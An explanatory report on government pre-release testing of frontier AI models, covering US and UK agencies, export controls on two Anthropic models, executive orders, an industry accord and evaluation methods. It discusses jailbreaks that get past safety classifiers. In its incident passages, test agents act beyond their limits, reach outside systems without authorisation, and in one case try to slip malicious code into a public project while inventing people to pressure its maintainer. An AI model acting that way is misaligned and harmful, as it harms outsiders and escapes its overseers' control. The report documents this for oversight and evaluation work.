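# Government Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment of Frontier AI Models and the Effect of Developer Cooperation on Regulatory Decisions

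## Frontier models, the agencies that test them and the agencies that can restrict them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The models that qualify change every few months, and the American companies that make them include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Because these models are general-purpose, one that repairs a bank's software can also look for ways to break into it, and its developer cannot predict every use. Some governments have therefore begun to test models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before their public release, a practice called pre-deployment assessment.

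Most of this testing happens by agreement. A developer gives the testers access, shares its own findings, fixes faults they point out and sometimes makes commitments about later models. "Cooperation" here means all of these voluntary acts. The benefit to the developer is much less clear. The fullest evidence comes from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and lifted them 18 days later, citing the company's work with the government.

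### What worries governments

Government testers concentrate on help with cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons. The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. Nearly all software contains flaws, and some of them (vulnerabilities) let an outsider crash a machine, steal from it or take it over. Finding a vulnerability and writing code that uses it (an exploit) used to take expertise that few people had. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the model Claude Mythos Preview in April, reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times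 without catching the flaw.

The evidence for biology and chemistry is less direct. By December 2025, the UK government's testers had found that models far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of both fields, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it described a more specific test, in which models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, using unpublished candidates for gene therapy. The models outperformed specialised protein models without being trained for the task. Shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, as Anthropic acknowledged, so the result falls far short of showing that a model could help create a weapon. It does show that a general model can do work that previously required a specialist tool.

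In all these fields, testers try to estimate "uplift", meaning help towards serious harm that a malicious person could not have got elsewhere, for instance from a search engine. Uplift is hard to separate from ordinary usefulness, because a defender who wants to patch a flaw and an attacker who wants to exploit it may ask the same question.

### Capabilities and safeguards

A capability is something the model can do when nothing restricts it. A safeguard is a measure the developer takes to hinder the use of a capability, such as training the model to decline certain requests, reviewing past use for signs of abuse, or adding a filter.

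The filter is usually a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Developers can set it to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through.

A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block, often by wording a request in an unusual way. Many jailbreaks unlock only one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful tasks.

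Capability tests and safeguard tests need different set-ups. NIST, the Commerce Department's standards body, explained in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers often supply a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed for capability tests. In a safeguard test, testers try to get past the protections, which stay on. A high score on a capability test doesn't show what an ordinary customer could get out of the finished product. Even if the safeguards do well in their own test, that result doesn't measure how much damage could follow if someone eventually got past them.

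Capabilities and safeguards also change at different speeds. A capability generally stays with a model after training, but a developer can replace a classifier in a couple of weeks, as Anthropic did in June 2026, and an attacker can find a new jailbreak at any time. The British testers had examined more than 30 models by the end of 2025 and found that every one could be jailbroken. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a model fully proof against jailbreaks is probably impossible. If that is right, a government has to judge how much a given jailbreak unlocks and how much effort it takes, rather than whether a model can be jailbroken at all. Both judgments depend heavily on information that the developer holds.

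### Who can test

The main American testing unit is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. It signs voluntary agreements with developers, evaluates their models for national security risks and assesses foreign models. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

CAISI has no power to block a release. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its official duties as guidelines, evaluations, coordination with other agencies and representation abroad, none of which allows it to approve, delay or forbid a model. Congress had not given the centre a permanent legal basis when the centre expanded its agreements in May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. If a developer refuses to take part, or releases a model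 over the testers' objections, CAISI can only inform others.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, began as the AI Safety Institute under an executive order that President Joe Biden signed in 2023. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but the institute remained. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. The centre continued to test for cyber, biological and chemical risks much as before.

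The latest name change followed Executive Order 14434 of September 29, 2026, in which Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, found that the order changed no statute and put no obligation on private parties. By October 12, the news outlet CNA was using the new name, Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The centre's duties are worded almost exactly as they were in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Nearly every document from the events of spring and summer 2026 carries the earlier name, CAISI.

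Other US agencies contribute to national security testing through a taskforce that CAISI chairs and that pools their expertise. One member is the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals intelligence agency. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* listed more than 10 member agencies by May 2026. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the NSA's director the separate role of deciding which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models", the category that the order's voluntary review is for. The designation does not ban a model, and under the order, the review provisions may not be read as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

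The Office of the National Cyber Director is a small White House office whose head is the President's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy. The director coordinates and advises but has no independent legal authority, according to a Lawfare analysis, *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight*. The NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director on the covered-model decision, but the National Cyber Director cannot veto it. Influence in the White House can matter more than statutory authority, and lines of authority there have kept changing. In October, the President set up a new body for AI policy after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it.

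In Britain, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests AI models. It has more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before release. The OECD describes it as the world's first government-backed AI safety body and the template for its American counterpart. It works by agreement with developers, including American ones, and had tested Fable 5's safeguards by the day the model launched. Its findings can inform US officials but do not bind them.

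### Who can restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), another part of the Commerce Department, had the power to restrict a model. It administers US export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad and to whom. BIS can require a company to get a government licence before sending an item to specified foreign destinations or persons. It can impose this requirement on a single company through an "is informed" letter, a confidential written notice covering a particular item. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received such a letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Secretary Lutnick signed it personally, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

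Formally, this power covers only foreign access and does not apply to an American customer in the United States. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off access to both models for everyone. Lawyers dispute whether typing a question to a model over the internet involves an "export" at all, as the Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explained within weeks of the letter.

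Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, described the split between testing and restricting at a congressional hearing that S&P Global (2026) covered in July. Kessler said that the June letter was based on an evaluation of the risks of letting the models spread. When asked whether BIS had done that evaluation itself, Kessler said that another part of the department handles assessment, and named CAISI. A congressman then asked what would happen if the next company did not come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that developers were now aware that BIS could restrict how widely their models spread.

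The power to test models and the power to restrict them are easily confused because CAISI and BIS belong to the same department and answer to the same Secretary. When Lutnick re-established the centre in 2025, the department also named BIS among the bureaus it would work with, so CAISI's findings can reach BIS easily. But the separation matters for judging what cooperation achieves, because developers do much of their cooperating with CAISI, which cannot lift a restriction even if its staff are fully satisfied. Only the Secretary and BIS can do that, and they may consider factors that no tester measured. Anyone who claims that cooperation changed a decision therefore has to show how it influenced the Secretary or BIS.

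### Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Until spring 2026, the Trump administration had mostly treated AI safety rules as an obstacle in a race with China. Claude Mythos Preview did much to change that. Anthropic announced the model on April 7 and said it did not plan to make it generally available, because the company did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous outputs. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to a group of companies and organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic was also discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials.

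Within a month the White House was reportedly considering a mandatory review of models before release, and Tom's Hardware named Mythos as the catalyst. Axios, in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, called the May 5 expansion of CAISI's testing agreements a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach. On June 2, Trump ordered a voluntary review instead, in Executive Order 14409.

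The order names no model, so the case that Mythos Preview caused it rests on press reports and on how closely the order's content and timing match the model, which they do well. The order defines covered models only by their cyber abilities, the area where Mythos Preview stood out. Anthropic also wrote on June 30 that it had spent the past ten weeks working with the government as officials developed the order's approach, so that work began about two weeks after the model was announced.

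On June 9, a week after the order, Anthropic released two successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival system. When a classifier triggers, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead, and the user is notified. Mythos 5 has the cyber safeguards removed. At launch it was available only to those who already had Mythos Preview, as an upgrade that Anthropic rated comparable or somewhat stronger. The company was also planning a variant for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on.

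Filters separate Fable 5, which anyone could buy, from Mythos 5, which was reserved for vetted defenders. According to Anthropic's early figures, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without any fallback to the older model, and in those sessions customers got effectively the performance of Mythos 5. A report of a jailbreak in Fable 5 could alarm officials so quickly because the filters guarded what Anthropic described as the strongest cyber model in the world. Because the safeguards were filters, Anthropic could respond by changing a classifier without retraining the underlying model.

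The main events from April to October 2026:

- April 7: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview.
- May 5: CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- June 2: Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- June 9: Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- June 12: The Commerce Department puts export controls on both models.
- June 30: The Commerce Department lifts the controls.
- September 29: Trump signs Executive Order 14434.
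- October 4: Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force.

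## How the US government gets access to a model before release

An American developer can give the government access to a model before release in two ways. It can sign an agreement with CAISI, which tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, or use the review that Executive Order 14409 created in June 2026, which covers cyber abilities. Both are voluntary, and a company can use both. Since September, six companies have also promised to hire outside auditors, but that promise doesn't give the government access to their models.

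### CAISI's agreements

CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements on August 29, 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each was a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of intent that courts normally don't enforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after their public release. It planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart. The institute and the companies would also research how to measure and reduce risks.

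In March, NIST (2026) gave more detail in slides for an advisory committee. Developers give CAISI "privileged access" to their models before and after deployment. CAISI shares its results with them confidentially, so that they can improve their safeguards and CAISI can improve its methods. Developers also waive their terms of service, which usually prohibit the jailbreak attempts that CAISI's testers need to make. NIST counted three such memoranda with frontier developers at the time, one more than the 2024 announcement had covered, but did not name the third company.

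On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements to fit Secretary Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 list of AI policies. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda. The full texts of the old and new agreements are not public, so outsiders can't tell what changed.

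According to NIST's May announcement, the agreements allow testers to use models with reduced or removed safeguards and to work in classified environments. Working in classified environments presumably lets them use secret material, such as what intelligence agencies know about foreign hacking tools, without sending it to a company's servers.

Specialists from elsewhere in the government join in through CAISI's interagency group, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. A standards body employs few people who understand nuclear weapons or military networks, and other agencies employ many. When the taskforce began in November 2024, NIST listed these members:

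- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the department's own AI office
- the Energy Department, with ten national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security and its cyber agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure
- the National Institutes of Health

These agencies lend experts and equipment, develop tests together, and run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. Besides the dangers CAISI usually names, their work covers radiological and nuclear security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

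According to the March slides, the taskforce is also responsible for passing findings to other parts of the national security community for use in their own work. "Confidential" therefore probably means that the public won't see a result, though many officials may. No published term restricts what an agency can do with findings it receives. A company deciding how much to share has reason to care, because a test it agreed to in order to improve safeguards could also provide grounds for a restriction.

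CAISI can keep testing a model after release, which matters because developers change their safeguards and outsiders find new jailbreaks. The programme's best-known figure is the more than 40 evaluations CAISI had completed by May 2026. These include evaluations of models already on sale, and NIST did not say how many took place before release. It also did not say how many models were evaluated, and one model could account for several evaluations.

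Other important terms are also not public. NIST has not disclosed how long before release a developer must hand over a model, or whether testers get a minimum amount of time. The 2024 announcement covered "major new models" without explaining who decides which ones are major. NIST also hasn't said what happens if a model does badly in testing. It wrote in May that the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that the developer decides whether to add a safeguard, postpone the launch or go ahead anyway. No published term would stop a developer from releasing a model that testers found gave serious help with a pathogen.

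### The review under Executive Order 14409

The June 2 order put other agencies in charge. Its text in the Federal Register assigns the design of the review to the Treasury, to the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) acting through the NSA, and to the Department of Homeland Security acting through CISA. They had 60 days, until August 1, and had to consult several White House officials and the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST. CAISI does not appear in the order, although it had announced its new agreements only four weeks earlier and Lutnick had made it industry's main point of contact for testing. A Commerce spokesperson declined to answer questions about the omission, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

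Put in order, the process has four steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified set of benchmarks for the cyber capabilities of AI models and set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Department of War.
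3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The threshold is secret as well, so a company can't tell from the order whether its next model will qualify. This is presumably why the order lets companies ask while a model is still in development. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

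Only cyber capabilities count towards the designation. A model that gave real help with a biological weapon but was only mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order, and the government would have to rely on CAISI's agreements to get access to it before release.

The order also doesn't specify which agency receives the model, only that the developer gives access to "the Federal Government". The NSA and CISA both belong to the TRAINS Taskforce, so the same specialists could test a model under either arrangement. But the order doesn't require that, and a company that already works with CAISI can't tell from the text whether that work counts under the order.

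To protect the developer, the agencies had to write requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, nondisclosure, how the government may use the model, and insider risk (the danger that someone with legitimate access steals or leaks it). An unreleased frontier model is very valuable to a competitor or a foreign intelligence service, and keeping copies in more places creates more opportunities to steal it.

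### What the 30 days count from

Under the order, the 30 days run up to the date the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Press reports often describe them instead as a period before public release, as in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

If a company plans to give a covered model to a group of banks and utilities on October 1 and sell it to the public on December 1, the government's access under the order would begin on September 1 at the earliest. The review period would end before the banks and utilities got the model, and the order sets no further review in the two months before the public launch. If the order had existed in April, the review of Claude Mythos Preview would have been timed to the day Anthropic gave the model to its Project Glasswing partners, since the company had no plan for general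 release.

"Up to" makes 30 days a maximum, so a company that handed over a model three days before its partners received it would still meet the terms. The order also doesn't let testers extend the period if they find something alarming near the end, so they would have to ask the company to wait.

The White House had considered a longer review. Under the draft that Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described on May 20, developers would have shared their models at least 90 days before public release and given some critical infrastructure providers access. An earlier unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Trump postponed the signing in May, and the June version shortened the period to 30 days. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quoted Politico as calling the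 change the AI industry's "latest victory" against heavier federal oversight.

It was a victory, but the two periods are measured differently. As Axios reported, the draft's 90 days were a minimum, counted back from public release, while the 30 days are a maximum, counted back from release to partners. If the partner stage lasted two months and the government got its full 30 days, officials would first see the model about 90 days before the public did, much as in the draft. If a company skipped the partner stage, officials would have a month at most, and possibly much less. Replacing a minimum with a maximum is probably worse for testers than losing 60 days.

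### The ban on licensing, and its limits

Under Section 3(c), the review provisions do not allow officials to make a company get a licence, a permit or advance clearance before it develops a new AI model, publishes it or releases it to others. A company that ignores the review therefore does not violate the order.

The licensing clause begins "Nothing in this section", so it limits only what officials can build on section 3. Section 5 of the order preserves federal agencies' existing legal authority, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. Under section 5, the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer couldn't sue based on the licensing clause alone. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without needing section 3.

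Critics have argued that the voluntary label is misleading. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, described the administration's control over releases as the functional equivalent of a licensing regime. In June, Skadden lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) were more cautious, writing in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that the framework could provide a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. The two views are compatible, because the order gives nobody the power to refuse a release, but a company that knows about the government's other powers may not feel free to decline a review.

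### The vulnerability clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of the order addresses the software flaws that models find. It told the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, consulting the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA, and collaborating with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure on a voluntary basis. A model like Mythos Preview can find flaws faster than software maintainers can fix them, and several companies may scan the same program and report the same flaw.

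The clearinghouse has to coordinate the scanning so that different efforts don't interfere with each other. It also looks for vulnerabilities itself and confirms that they are real, then helps decide which to fix first and gets the patches to the people who need them. None of these tasks involves judging whether a model is safe to release.

Section 2(c) of the order told Homeland Security to make cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, easier to get for federal agencies, state and local authorities, and critical infrastructure operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The officials who review a covered model as a possible danger therefore also have reasons to want it in use quickly, at least among defenders, so a long review has drawbacks for them as well as for the developer.

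### The unpublished framework

The agencies had two months to turn section 3 into a working procedure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 3 a White House official told reporters that the framework had been complete by the deadline, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that officials would discuss it with industry the next day. The companies at the August 4 meeting included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. They agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026).

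Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration decided to give the framework's details only to participating companies. The order requires secrecy for the benchmarking but not for the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not published the framework as of September 10. Everything publicly known about its contents therefore comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them, and some of it is vague.

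According to these accounts, the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which reported the definition on August 4, found no clear explanation of either "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The definition also differs from the order's. "National security risks" could include biological and chemical risks, which the order leaves out, and "closed-source" excludes open-source models, which the order does not exempt.

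That group consists of open models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Another outlet also reported the exemption, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). According to Axios, the framework states that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models after release.

For a tester, access before release matters more with an open model than with a closed one. If a problem appears after launch, the developer of a closed model can change a classifier or switch the model off. The developer of an open model can't do either for copies that people have already downloaded, so testing before release is the last chance to act on a finding.

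One practical defence of the exemption is that many of the best open models come from Chinese companies, which have little reason to give Washington an unreleased model. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework is "a pre-release cooperation mechanism" and was never the right tool for such models. That seems correct about Chinese models, but it doesn't explain why the framework should leave out American open models, whose developers might well cooperate. Nolan found that some companies that work with open models don't know whether they could submit one.

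Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their public release. Results from an unfinished model may not hold for the finished one. But by that stage the company has already spent most of the money and may have a launch date in mind, so delay is at its most expensive. Under the reported terms, the model would stay in a high-security environment during the review, with detailed logs of everyone who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, and no single agency would run the review.

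Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days, without specifying whose employees. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the term matters because companies often use new models internally for months before selling them, and most oversight proposals have not covered that period. But the order calls for rules on insider risk while the government has access, so the limit could equally apply to government employees. It is hard to tell which reading is right without the text.

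Companies outside the process also don't know which trusted partners will get early access, and neither the British government nor the European Union would tell Axios whether it expected to be among them. The US government had already been seeing models before release without waiting for the framework. It worked with OpenAI ahead of the July 9 launch of GPT-5.6, and Google announced on July 21 that it had given officials early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, according to Forlini.

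### The White House Accord and company-hired auditors

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the President's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, was not among them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* set out the four layers of control that each company promised:

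1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities of the company's models and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the possibility that a model hacks or enters a technical system in ways nobody intended.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
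4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The concern about models breaking into other systems came from recent testing incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and got into outside systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. Such accidents can happen long before a release, possibly before a CAISI evaluation or a 30-day review has begun.

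The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explained that it imposes no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance and sets up no government certification. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord leaves open whether its measures could later become law.

External audits under the accord differ from government testing. An auditor examines whether a company's controls work as the company intended, while a CAISI evaluation often starts from the model itself and tests what it could do for an attacker. A company could therefore pass its audit with a very dangerous model if its monitoring worked well, or fail with a harmless one if it didn't. The auditor also has to assess how the company monitors its models during training, which a government tester might never see.

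The auditors also differ from CAISI's testers in their independence, because the company chooses its auditor and presumably pays the bill, while CAISI's testers work for the government. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, and that works tolerably well, but financial auditors have detailed standards to apply and regulators who can punish them. The accord names no auditors and contains no technical standards for their tests. Kumari pointed out in *US AI accord* that the government also did not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Two companies could therefore both report a clean audit after very different examinations.

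There is still a good case for auditors, because without them a company's management may be the only judge of whether its controls work. National Law Review also argued that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete, and that developers know things about their systems that regulators don't. An auditor who works inside a company for months could learn more about how it handles risk than a government team that has a model for a few weeks.

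But the government may never learn of a bad audit. Under the accord, the auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board, and the company doesn't have to pass them on. Officials who could restrict the model will see the findings only if the company shares them or someone leaks them. With a bad CAISI evaluation, the government already has the results, and they can reach other agencies through TRAINS. Sharing an audit is therefore another form of cooperation, and a company will find it easier to share a good one.

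In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The practices cover cases in which an agent, without instruction from anyone, takes significant actions that get around its operator's controls. The agencies recommend that developers prepare ways to shut down such an agent, confirm that they have contained it before work resumes, and notify the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* noted that the practices also recommend independent external auditors. In this case, CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, worked openly with the NSA and CISA, two of the agencies that had designed the order's review, to develop the practices.

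The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how and when it will introduce its technical controls, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance, according to a White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

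Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order of the other deadlines is also odd, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has to have minimum standards for the controls the auditor will assess. These standards are internal, so unless the companies agree on common ones at their meetings, each auditor may have to assess a company against its own rules.

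## How evaluators measure dangerous capabilities

Evaluators start with a general worry, such as that a model could help someone break into a company's network, and turn it into tasks they can score. They run the model on those tasks with some of its safeguards off, compare its scores with those of other models and human experts, and judge how much danger the scores imply. CAISI shares its results on unreleased American models confidentially, so the best public examples are British tests of Anthropic's Mythos models and CAISI's reports on Chinese models.

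The American and British institutes used to publish pre-release tests together. In late 2024 they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before deployment, and the UK AI Security Institute wrote about the tests that November and December.

### From a threat to a task

A useful test starts from a particular attacker and harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that evaluators specify the harmful outcome, who would cause it, what tools that person already has, and which bottleneck the model removes. They can then ask whether the model makes the attack faster, larger, more reliable, easier to hide, or possible with less expertise.

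A criminal group that gets into a company's network with a stolen password may get no further because it lacks the skill to move from one machine to the next. Evaluators can test whether a model supplies that skill by building an imitation company network, called a cyber range, and telling the model to take it over. "The Last Ones", the range in UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that a human expert would take about 20 hours to complete them.

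UK AISI had only two cyber ranges in May 2026. Most cyber tasks are much smaller than a range. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to exploit a weakness in a system to find a hidden string of characters, called the flag. ExploitBench, a public set of tasks from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each vulnerability, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can.

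Evaluators can't safely have a model make a nerve agent, so chemistry tests rely heavily on questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, used a public multiple-choice test called WMDP-Chem. The models it compared scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, while random guessing would score 25%. The report acknowledges that picking the right option out of four doesn't show that a model would help someone in a conversation.

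Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule), on October 28, 2026. It is the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose the subject. Experts put together 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. DualChem is closer to real use than earlier benchmarks, which concentrated on openly harmful requests, because it asks realistic questions whose answers could be used for good or harm.

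Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it to survey the field, not to check any one model before release. Models typically got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. Scale had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

The accuracy figures are hard to interpret without knowing how chemists score on the same questions, or how much a correct answer would help a beginner. They will probably be most useful for comparing successive models, because Scale has kept the questions private, so developers can't train on them.

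### Tools, budgets and best performance

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it attack a network, evaluators put it in a scaffold, a program that runs the commands the model writes, shows it the output and lets it try again. They also decide when it has to stop, usually by limiting the number of tokens (short pieces of text) it can read and write.

The UK AI Security Institute found that the token limit was starting to matter more. Most models had previously got stuck early, so a larger budget mainly raised costs. On The Last Ones, the institute allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit. The institute later varied the budget on seven benchmarks. Success rates rose by up to 25% with more computing, and newer models gained the most, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks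 systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

A fixed compute budget tends to understate each new model's capabilities by more than it did the last model's. For this reason, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* criticised the habit of reporting a single score, which doesn't show how much compute the model could use. A well-funded attacker can give the model a larger budget than the testers did.

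Evaluators also look for the instructions and settings that get the best performance from a model, a process they call elicitation. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model, an open one from a Beijing company, scored 5–10% lower on high-school mathematics contests without a prompt that the developer recommends. Prompt wording could easily matter for dangerous tasks too, such as a 20-hour attack on a network.

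A model that refuses a task can also look unable to do it. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* checked 6,390 records of test runs for problems such as refusals and faulty tools. When CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it tested the other three with their classifiers off to reduce refusals, but every model kept the tendency to refuse that its developer had trained into it. GLM-5.2 is an open model, so anyone who downloads it can remove that tendency, and it might score higher in an attacker's hands. The difference is probably small for cyber tasks, because GLM-5.2 never refused in the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to check.

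Realistic conditions can also make a test dangerous. Human hackers use the internet, so UK AISI gave models open internet access in its ranges. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July test in which the institute ran one cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released to vetted users in June, took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

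Some of those runs had faulty instructions that made the task appear unsolvable unless the agent went beyond its limits. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. UK AISI now requires a reason for giving a model internet access and is building monitoring that can stop a run in progress. Tighter limits could make scores less representative of what an attacker would get, but that is a smaller problem than accidentally attacking outsiders during a test.

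### Scoring the runs

Capture-the-flag challenges are easy to score, because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. ExploitBench gives partial credit through 16 markers, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. On a range, testers record how many steps the model completed and whether it reached the end. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* pointed out that the later steps of The Last Ones take longer and need more specialist knowledge. A model that reaches step 16 has therefore done less than half the work.

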